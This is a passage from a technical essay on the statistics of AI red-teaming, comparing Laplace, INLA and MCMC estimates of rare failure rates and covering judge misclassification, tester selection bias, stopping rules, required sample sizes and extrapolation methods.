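The percentages in the fourth column measure agreement with MCMC, not coverage of the true variance. Ferkingstad and Rue say they aimed to match MCMC rather than the true values. For the intercept, uncorrected INLA came closest to the true value on average, but its 95% interval held only 92.6% of the MCMC draws, compared with 93.5% for corrected INLA.

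Underestimating the variance is dangerous in red-teaming because it makes attack methods look too similar, so an upper bound on a new method's failure rate would be too low. Estimates of the standard deviation averaged 0.72 for uncorrected INLA and 0.85 for MCMC. A method at the 97.5th percentile has 4.1 times the median method's odds of failure with the smaller value and 5.3 times with the larger.

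The correction uses two estimates that INLA has already computed for the intercept and similar parameters, the peak of the Gaussian and an improved mean that allows for skewness. For each value of τ, it adds half the squared distance between them, measured in standard deviations, to the log posterior for τ. A cap prevents very large changes. Ferkingstad and Rue also tried a version that retained the skewness and never saw a significant difference.

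### Fewer outcomes and larger differences between groups

With only two outcomes per cluster, both INLA and MCMC failed under vague priors. Ferkingstad and Rue switched to more informative priors and simulated 200 datasets. The variance estimates averaged 0.667 for uncorrected INLA, 1.104 for corrected INLA and 0.956 for MCMC, so the correction raised the INLA average above the MCMC one.

In a trial of toenail infection treatments with 294 patients, the standard deviation between patients was about 4 on the log-odds scale, and uncorrected INLA severely underestimated the variance. In datasets simulated from this trial, the correction to INLA was very accurate for standard deviations below 4 but increasingly too weak from 4 upward. The jailbreak study's standard deviation of 1.74 between prompts is well below that limit. A set of twelve attacks in which one nearly always works and the other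 eleven almost never do could exceed it.

*A reduced rank model for spatial categorical data with many classes* (2026) also reports severe bias in a nested Laplace approximation when the model's latent effects had small precisions, meaning large variances. The bias shrank as the precisions grew.

Ferkingstad and Rue found no need for their correction to INLA in one of their models once each observation combined about ten or more trials. That threshold doesn't apply to rare failures, because the curvature of the likelihood depends on n · p(1 − p). Ten trials at their typical rate of 7.6% give about 0.7. At a failure rate of 0.1%, a red team needs about 700 attempts per method to match that. In their simulation of 300 counts, uncorrected INLA generally became less accurate as zeros became more common, which fits this reasoning, but the corrected version still worked well.

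Findings from other studies differ on how serious the problem is. *Asymptotics of numerical integration for two-level mixed models* (2022) treats Laplace as numerical integration with one point per group. For 100 clusters of seven binary outcomes, its theory requires two points, so it advises against Laplace. Capanu, Gönen and Begg, in *A hybrid Bayesian Laplacian approach for generalized linear mixed models*, found the approximation surprisingly good for binary data in small clusters.

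*Fitting logistic multilevel models with crossed random effects* (2016) is relevant to tests in which several testers use the same prompts. Maximum likelihood with a marginal Laplace approximation sometimes estimated a variance as exactly zero, especially when the true variance was small and there were fewer than 4,000 observations. INLA never did, but tended to overestimate variances. With ten clusters of each kind and one observation per combination, INLA occasionally gave extremely inaccurate values. Its bias can therefore be upward or downward, depending on the design and the prior, so a red team can't correct it by always widening the interval in one direction.

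### Medical trials with zero events

A meta-analysis combines the results of several trials. When the outcome is a rare side effect, many trials have no events in one arm (single-zero trials) or in either arm (double-zero trials).

Günhan, Röver and Friede (2018), in *Meta-analysis of few studies involving rare events*, simulated 39 scenarios 10,000 times each, with two, three or five trials and baseline risks of 0.5% to 5%. The true log odds ratio between the arms ranged from −5 to 5, with a standard deviation of 0.28 across trials. The median trial had about 150 patients. With a baseline risk of 2% and a log odds ratio of −5, a treatment arm of 75 patients has about an 88% chance of no events.

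One study compared MCMC in Stan under two priors for the log odds ratio with maximum likelihood in the R package lme4, which by default uses a marginal Laplace approximation for models like this. The maximum likelihood fits failed to converge most often in scenarios with many zero-event trials. When the treatment lowered the risk or had no effect, the fits that converged gave badly biased estimates.

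Under a weakly informative prior, MCMC gave shorter intervals than the other two methods. The prior, a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 2.82, puts 95% of its probability on odds ratios between 1/250 and 250. Coverage was above 95% in every scenario except those with a log odds ratio of −5. At that value the data are sparsest and the true effect is almost 1.8 standard deviations from the prior's centre, so the prior pulls the estimate toward zero.

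The simulation mixes the Laplace approximation's error with the effect of the priors, because the likelihood fits had no priors, while even the MCMC runs with a vague prior for the treatment effect had an informative one for the spread between trials. In one real example with three trials and three events, maximum likelihood estimated the spread as zero and MCMC estimated it as 0.33. The median of the prior for the spread was 0.337, so the MCMC estimate came almost entirely from the prior.

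Mathes, Schulz and Kuss (2026), in *A beta-binomial model respecting randomization*, fitted three beta-binomial models by likelihood methods, without priors or MCMC. They used event probabilities of 1%, 2% and 5% and simulated 10,000 meta-analyses in each of 12 scenarios. Single-zero trials made up 16% to 62% of the total, and double-zero trials 6% to 36%. About 88% to 95% of the fits converged, and coverage among those was about 90% to 97%. If a failed fit counts as a miss, a method with 95% coverage and 88% convergence produces an interval containing the true value 84% of the time.

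Like these trials, attack categories with no failures have small counts and differing underlying rates. The two are most alike when a red team tests two versions of a model on the same categories. Each version then corresponds to a trial arm, and a category in which neither version fails provides little information about the ratio of their failure rates.

The resemblance is weaker when the team wants to estimate the failure rate itself. Zero failures in 1,000 attempts on one category is strong evidence that the rate is low, although it gives no information about a ratio. Trials in a meta-analysis also study the same treatment, whereas red-teamers choose attacks that differ from each other. Günhan and colleagues use a half-normal prior with scale 0.5 for the spread, which gives values above the jailbreak study's 1.74 a probability of only about one in 2,000. That prior is therefore unsuitable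 for a red team, though the team could reuse their Stan code.

### Saturated items in AI benchmarks

Item response theory gives each test-taker an ability and each question, or item, a difficulty. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Laplace-PSN-IRT*, applied a Laplace approximation to such a model of 12 AI models and 29,309 benchmark items. The probability of a correct answer is

c + (d − c)/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

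where θ is now the AI model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, a measures how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, c is the success rate from guessing and d is the highest achievable success rate. A neural network had already estimated these values. Mandujano Reyes fitted Gaussians only to the weights in its last layers, one for the abilities with the item parameters held fixed and one for the items with the abilities held fixed.

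He checked the results on withheld answers using the expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. It was 0.05 to 0.07 for abilities but 0.18 to 0.26 when both *a* and *b* could vary. Fitting on ten times more data did not reduce the error. The two parameters multiply each other in the formula, and a Gaussian could not represent their combined uncertainty. The error fell to about 0.08 when *a* was held fixed.

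There was no comparison of the Laplace posterior with MCMC, and calibration error is too coarse to substitute for one when failures are rare. If a model predicts a failure rate of 0.1% and the true rate is 1%, the absolute error is only 0.009, even though the prediction is too low by a factor of ten.

An item is saturated for a given ability if the predicted success rate is almost at its floor or ceiling, so that another answer would reveal little about the AI model. With item parameters fixed at their single best estimates, 88% of items carried almost no information at the strongest model's ability. Averaging over the Laplace posterior for difficulty reduced this share to 6.5%, because some plausible difficulties lie outside the saturated range.

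Part of that improvement may come from the Gaussian, which on the log-odds scale gives too much probability to high failure rates after a clean test. If the same happens with saturated items, the averaged information will be too high. The averages beat the single estimates in 8 of 10 tests of choosing a small set of items that preserves the models' ranking, but neither reliably beat random selection.

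### A simulation for red-team data

No published study appears to compare Laplace and MCMC directly on red-team data, and the closest work on AI evaluations addresses other questions. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses MCMC on a logistic-normal model to decide when an evaluation has enough data. Its default prior puts about 95% probability on success rates between 5% and 95%, so the prior would need changing for rare failures. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* simulates grouped questions in which the true rates did not come from the prior used in the analysis. Its Bayesian intervals still had close to the stated coverage, but the lowest average rate in those simulations was 17%.

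A small simulation could fill this gap:

| Part of the design | Setting |
|---|---|
| Groups | 12 attack methods with 20, 100 or 500 attempts each |
| True failure rates | Logistic-normal, with a median of 0.1%, 1% or 5% and τ of 0.25, 1 or 2 |
| Main priors | μ Gaussian with mean −5 and standard deviation 2; τ half-normal with scale 1 |
| Alternative prior | μ Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5 |
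| Methods | Joint Laplace, marginal Laplace, INLA with and without its correction, and the No-U-Turn Sampler, with the non-centred form for joint Laplace and the sampler |
| Repetitions | 2,000 datasets for each of the 27 combinations |

The main prior puts 95% of its probability on median failure rates between about 0.01% and 25%. The alternative prior covers roughly the same range as the default in *Knowing When to Stop*. Using it would show how much an unsuitable prior matters.

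The main result should be the 95% upper bound on the average failure rate over the whole population of attack methods. This average is determined by μ and τ. Fixed-rate coverage is the share of the 2,000 datasets whose bound is at least as high as the true average. With 2,000 datasets, the standard error of a coverage near 95% is about half a percentage point.

Coverage alone would not separate computational errors from the effects of the prior, so the simulation also needs an accurate reference posterior. Numerical integration can provide one without MCMC, using a fine grid over μ and τ and integrating over the twelve log-odds one at a time. For each dataset, the analyst would record how much of the reference posterior lies below each method's bound; an accurate method would give 95% each time.

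With a median failure rate of 0.1%, τ = 1 and 20 attempts per method, about two-thirds of the datasets would contain no failures. Results for those datasets should appear separately. Fits that fail or produce no valid interval should count as misses, since a red team that gets no interval from its real data can't simulate a replacement dataset.

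## Errors that remain with either method

Neither the Laplace approximation nor MCMC removes three problems in real red-teaming. The judge makes mistakes about which attempts failed, whereas in a simulation the failures are known. Testers choose the attacks they expect to work, whereas a simulation draws attempts at random from a stated distribution. The red team may also want to rule out failure rates far below what it can observe. MCMC can carry the extra uncertainty through to the interval if the analyst includes it in the model.

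### When the judge mislabels responses

A judge's sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and its specificity is the share of other responses that it lets pass. The rate at which it flags responses is then

flagged rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

The quantity 1 − specificity is the false-positive rate. When failures are common, both false positives and false negatives matter. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet one scores 60% and the other 46%. False positives dominate when failures are rare. With a true rate of 0.1% and a false-positive rate of 1%, the judge flags about 1.1% of responses, eleven times the true rate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) makes the general point that the relative error from false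 positives grows in proportion to the false-positive rate divided by the true rate.

Judges with false-positive rates well below 1% are hard to find. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on two sets of human-labelled responses. The best of them wrongly flagged 5.8% of the non-failures in one set and 3.9% in the other. The judge in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) had a lower false-positive rate, 2.3% on 600 labelled examples, but it missed 23.6% of the real failures. It missed 33% of failures in biology but 11.4% in cybersecurity, and its false-positive rate reached 7.6% for chemical threats.

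In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight judges on the same 1,040 responses from two small open models under an automated attack. One of the researchers labelled every response and found 48 failures, or 4.6%. The table shows results for four of the judges, with the researcher's labels treated as correct.

| Judge | Failures missed, of 48 | False flags, of 992 | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Flagged rate |
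|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 85% | 2.7% | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 94% | 2.0% | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 56% | 0.6% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 27% | 4.5% | 5.6% |

OpenAI Moderation's flag rate is the closest to the true failure rate of 4.6%, although only 13 of its 58 flags are real failures. Its false positives happen to offset the failures it missed, but not within each model separately. The human labels show little difference between the models, with failure rates of 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3. OpenAI Moderation flagged 3.5% of responses from Llama 2 and 7.7% from Llama 3, while the HarmBench classifier's rates were higher for Llama 2, at 4.4% against 1.9%.

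### Correcting for the judge

Solving the formula for p gives a corrected estimate:

p = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval for the estimate corrected for judge error, and a way to allocate human labels that shortens the interval. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the estimate's large-sample distribution, provided its denominator is not zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a small denominator makes the estimate unstable and can widen the interval sharply.

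Suppose a red team runs OpenAI Moderation on another 1,040 responses of the same kind, this time without human labels, and it again flags 58. The false-positive rate of 4.5% is almost the same as the true failure rate, and the correction's denominator is only 0.225. The corrected estimate is still right, at 4.6%. But if the tested model's failure rate were ten times lower, at 0.46%, the expected number of flags would fall only from 58 to 48, and chance alone moves the count by about seven in either direction.

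The next table gives 95% upper bounds on p, using uniform priors for the failure rate and any error rate the team has to estimate.

| What the team knows | 95% upper bound on p |
|---|---|
| 58 flags, and the judge's exact error rates | 10.5% |
| 58 flags, and error rates estimated from the first 1,040 human labels | roughly 15% |
| 58 flags, and error rates estimated from 200 human labels | roughly 40% |
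| Human labels for all 1,040 new responses, with 48 failures and no judge | 5.8% |

For the third row, the judge flagged 3 of 10 real failures and 9 of 190 other responses. The posterior reaches so high because ten failures are too few to rule out a sensitivity of 10% or less, and a judge that misses nearly all failures would flag few responses even if failures were common.

With 45 flags, the flagged rate is below the estimated false-positive rate, so the formula gives −0.9%. The posterior is highest at p = 0 and decreases as p increases. Even with 1,040 human labels used to estimate the error rates, the posterior's upper bound is about 9%.

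A Gaussian fit is also inaccurate here. For 58 flags and 1,040 labels, the usual large-sample interval is −4.0% to 13.3%. The lower end is impossible, and the upper end is too low because p depends on a ratio with an uncertain denominator, which gives the posterior a long right tail. For 45 flags, the posterior peaks at zero, so the Laplace approximation on the failure-rate scale fails as it does after a clean test.

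MCMC handles both the edge and the tail, and its interval is wide because the data contain little information. For one judge and one failure rate, independent draws can replace MCMC. The team draws the flagged rate, the false-positive rate and the sensitivity from their separate Beta posteriors and keeps the draws in which the flagged rate lies between the other two. It then converts each remaining draw to a value of p and weights it by one over the absolute difference between the sensitivity and the false-positive rate.

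Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, worked through a medical case with the same structure. In April 2020, researchers tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for coronavirus antibodies, and 50 tested positive. In earlier checks, the test had given 2 false positives among 401 people known to be uninfected and 103 correct positives among 122 known to be infected. Gelman and Carpenter's Stan fit gave a 95% interval of 0 to 1.8% for the infected share. The original study had reported 2.5% to 4.2%, after adjusting for how its volunteers differed from the county's population.

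Gelman and Carpenter then let the test's error rates vary between laboratories, since the checks came from 13 studies of specificity and 3 of sensitivity. With a weak prior on that variation, the interval became 0 to 16%, because three studies were too few to rule out a very low sensitivity at the site in question. A stronger prior, based on how much such tests plausibly vary, gave an interval of 0.1% to 2.1%. Gelman and Vehtari (2022), in *Sensitivity and specificity in coronavirus testing*, provide code for a reanalysis of the same data.

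A red team faces the same choice when it calibrates a judge on one model and uses it on another. The figures in *AI Security Leaderboard* suggest that error rates differ so much between subjects that a single pooled calibration would give intervals that are too narrow.

### Reviewing flags, and a judge that flags nothing

When failures are rare, estimating the false-positive rate well enough takes many labels. For example, estimating a rate of 1% to within 0.1 percentage points takes about 40,000 labelled non-failures. Having a person check every response that the judge flags is usually less work. At a false-positive rate of 1%, 10,000 attempts produce about 100 false flags to check. If the reviewer makes no mistakes, this check removes all the false positives, and the rate of confirmed failures is sensitivity × p.

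Neither method corrects for failures that the judge misses. After n attempts with no confirmed failures, the upper bound is about 3/(n × sensitivity), where sensitivity is the share of failures the judge catches. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) measured sensitivity on 596 completions with human labels. A dedicated classifier caught 97% of the failures, while three small general-purpose language models caught 65%, 17% and 6%. For 1,000 attempts without a confirmed failure, the bound is 0.31% with the classifier and 5.1% with the worst of the language models. *Catching One in Five* (2026) concludes that a judge's reported failure rate of 0% cannot bound the true rate without independent human data.

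### What the evalstats simulations cover

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, presents evalstats, a Python package for small AI evaluations. It corrects for the judge without estimating sensitivity and specificity, using a method called prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form, the estimate is

flagged rate on all responses + (human failure rate − flagged rate) on a random labelled subset

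The second part measures the judge's bias, and the interval includes the uncertainty in that measurement. Evalstats gives the judge's scores less weight when they agree poorly with the human labels.

Arawjo tested nine corrected significance tests in about 3.7 million simulated comparisons with no real difference between the groups. The corrected tests kept their false-alarm rate near the intended 5%, but uncorrected tests did not, even with judges that agreed well with people. In one pass-or-fail scenario, the uncorrected test gave a false alarm about 37% of the time, although the judge had a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with a maximum of 1).

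The package reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items and makes no correction with fewer than 15 human labels. Its main comparison function also requires at least 50 judged items for the correction. Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels per condition, and by his figures, a judge with a kappa below 0.41 is not worth using. OpenAI Moderation's kappa was 0.21 in Wan and colleagues' experiment.

These minimums don't apply to rare failures. The lowest simulated failure rate was 2%. At a failure rate of 0.1%, there is a 97% chance that 30 randomly chosen responses include no failure. If the judge also flags none of them, agreement is perfect and the correction is calculated as if the judge made no errors. Arawjo acknowledges the problem and suggests adding two invented labels per condition, one false positive and one false negative. With 30 real labels, that gives a standard error of several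 percentage points, which reflects the real uncertainty but is too large to be useful for a rate of 0.1%.

### Attempts that testers choose

The binomial likelihood assumes that each attempt comes from the distribution the team wants to describe. But skilled testers drop unproductive attacks and repeat promising ones. The failure rate they observe therefore depends on how they choose attacks, so it may describe the risk from expert attackers but not the risk in ordinary use.

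Suppose a team makes 900 attempts with known attack methods and sees 45 failures, then makes 100 ordinary requests and sees none. Pooling them gives a failure rate of 4.5%. If attacks make up 1% of real traffic, they add only about 0.05 percentage points to the failure rate in deployment. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 100 ordinary requests, whose failure rate has an upper bound of 2.9%. Weighting categories by their share of traffic corrects for differences that the team has recorded. Gelman and Carpenter note that no adjustment can remove selection bias from an opt-in sample without strong assumptions. The same is true of bias from how testers choose prompts within a category.

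The prompts may not test what the team intends. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts that a published benchmark listed as forbidden political activity under OpenAI's policy. They found only one that a model would clearly have broken the policy by answering.

Reporting the most successful attack adds a further bias. If 20 attacks all have a true success rate of 2% and the team tries each 50 times, there is an 80% chance that at least one will succeed three or more times, an observed rate of at least 6%. Estimating the winning attack's rate from fresh attempts alone removes this bias. A hierarchical model of all 20 attacks reduces it by pulling extreme results toward the average, but the team can fit this model only if it has kept the results for the other 19.

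### Stopping at the first failure

Testers also choose when to stop. Suppose one team plans 100 attempts and sees a single failure, which happens to be on the last attempt. Another team plans to continue until something fails, and its first failure also comes on attempt 100. The likelihoods are

- fixed number of attempts: 100 · p · (1 − p)^99
- stop at the first failure: p · (1 − p)^99

The factor of 100 counts the places where the failure could have occurred. It doesn't depend on p, so it cancels when the analyst rescales the posterior. With a uniform prior, both teams get Beta(2, 100) and a 95% interval of 0.24% to 5.4%.

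The coverage differs. When a team stops at the first failure, on attempt N, the interval runs from about 0.24/N to 5.6/N. For any small p, the product N·p has approximately an exponential distribution with mean one, and the interval contains p when N·p is between 0.24 and 5.6. The probability of that is

e^(−0.24) − e^(−5.6) ≈ 78%

With 100 planned attempts and a true rate of 1%, coverage was 92%. Nearly all of the extra misses come from tests where the first failure happened early by chance, which put the whole interval above the true rate. The raw rate 1/N is even worse, averaging 4.7% over many such tests at the same true rate.

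A Bayesian can reply that the interval describes p given the observed results, so by the likelihood principle it doesn't matter what the tester would have done after a different result. Coverage averaged over the prior also stays at 95% under any stopping rule that uses only the results so far.

Frequentist coverage is a property of the whole procedure, so the bound depends on the stopping rule. If the number of attempts is fixed in advance at 100 and one fails, the classical 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 4.7%. If testing instead stops at the first failure, and that failure comes on attempt 100, the bound is 3.0%, because a result at least this favourable requires 99 attempts without a failure.

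The Jeffreys prior does not fit neatly into either position, because its formula depends on the design. For a fixed number of attempts it is Beta(1/2, 1/2), and the resulting interval has about 89% coverage if the team actually stops at the first failure. The version derived for that stopping rule, Beta(0, 1/2), restores 95% coverage for small p, but using it makes the posterior depend on the stopping rule.

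Stopping at the first failure does little harm to safety claims, because the 95% upper bound from the uniform prior then has 99% coverage. Stopping when the results look good is dangerous. If a team wants an upper bound of 1% and checks after every attempt, it can stop after about 300 attempts with no failures, 470 with one, 630 with two or 770 with three. When the true rate is just above 1%, a team that checks only at 300 attempts has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that the rate is below 1%. A team that can stop at any of the four points has about an 11% chance, and the risk keeps growing with further checks.

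Two teams with the same data and prior get the same posterior, even if they used different rules for when to stop testing. A Bayesian who trusts the prior has no reason to adjust the posterior for the stopping rule, but a reader who doesn't share the prior has good reason to ask how the team decided to stop. The team can satisfy both by fixing the sample size in advance, or by using wider classical intervals designed to hold at every possible stopping time. Neither helps if the team discards a batch that contained a failure and starts again without reporting it, because the published count is then wrong.

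### How many attempts a target requires

When a test finds no failures in n attempts, the upper bound is about 3/n, so a bound of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 attempts. Labeling them at one minute each would take 5,000 hours. A judge with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would raise about 300 false alarms over those attempts.

A model that meets the target can still fail the test. The table shows how the chance of passing depends on the true rate and on how many failures the team decides beforehand to allow.

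| Failures allowed | Attempts for a bound of 1 in 100,000 | Chance of passing at a true rate of 1 in 200,000 | Chance of passing at a true rate of 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 474,000 | 31% | 92% |
| 3 | 775,000 | 46% | 99% |

Measuring a rare failure rate takes far more attempts than bounding it. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of one tenth of that rate requires ten million runs.

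### Estimating rates that are too low to count

Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE), the method that Reichherzer and colleagues used on models trained to write secure code, avoids most of these attempts by measuring the failure rate in altered versions of the model that fail often, then extrapolating to the model of interest. It assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate follows a straight line between the two. It estimates both the rate at the starting point and the slope of the line from one batch of 1,024 labelled responses.

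Reichherzer and colleagues compared 41 ALE estimates with direct counts from much larger samples. Thirty-seven estimates were within a factor of three of the direct counts, for rates down to a few in 100,000. A typical estimate was off by a factor of about 1.4. Of the other four, one was an eighth of the direct count and another was five times too high.

If the 41 comparisons were independent, a uniform prior would give a 95% interval of about 77% to 96% for the share of new cases within a factor of three. Many of them share a model or a task, so the real uncertainty is larger. Every comparison also needed at least five directly counted failures, so the comparisons provide no evidence about rates too low to count directly. All the tests used one model with eight billion parameters, fixed prompts and short pieces of code.

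ALE also produces a second estimate by reweighting the failures in the same batch, which is importance sampling applied to the model's responses. This estimate requires the altered model to fail in the same ways as the original, though it doesn't require the straight line. When the two models failed differently, the second estimate could be badly wrong, and in one case it was 1.3% of the direct count. An auditor can't check this condition without a large sample of the original model's failures, which the method is meant to avoid needing.

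Kim and colleagues apply importance sampling to the inputs using the cross-entropy method, which learns from the failures found so far which inputs tend to cause them, and then samples those inputs more often. They weight each failure to correct for this oversampling and so estimate the original failure rate. The gain depends on failures being concentrated in a few inputs. Kim and colleagues tested three models on school mathematics problems with interchangeable names and numbers, taking a majority vote over several answers. For one model and one type of problem, 86% of the failures occurred when one of the numbers had a particular value.

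The method needed up to 156 times fewer runs than ordinary sampling for an interval of the same width, but that was an outlier, and many of the gains were between one- and fivefold. Gains were generally larger when more answers went into the vote, because voting removes random mistakes and leaves systematic ones. A red team that counts every harmful response doesn't use voting, and Kim and colleagues warn that the method may work less well on single answers.

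The 99% intervals came from a Gaussian approximation. Kim and colleagues drew 100 sets of samples at each size and reported only the settings where coverage was within one percentage point of 99%. A team with one set of samples can't screen its result that way. If that set misses an important group of failures, both the estimate and its standard error will be too low.

To limit this risk, Kim and colleagues draw between 10% and 50% of the final samples from the original distribution. At 10%, about 10,000 of 100,000 samples come from that distribution. If the learned distribution never produces a certain kind of failure, only those 10,000 samples help bound its rate. Even if none of them shows the failure, the upper bound is still about 3 in 10,000.
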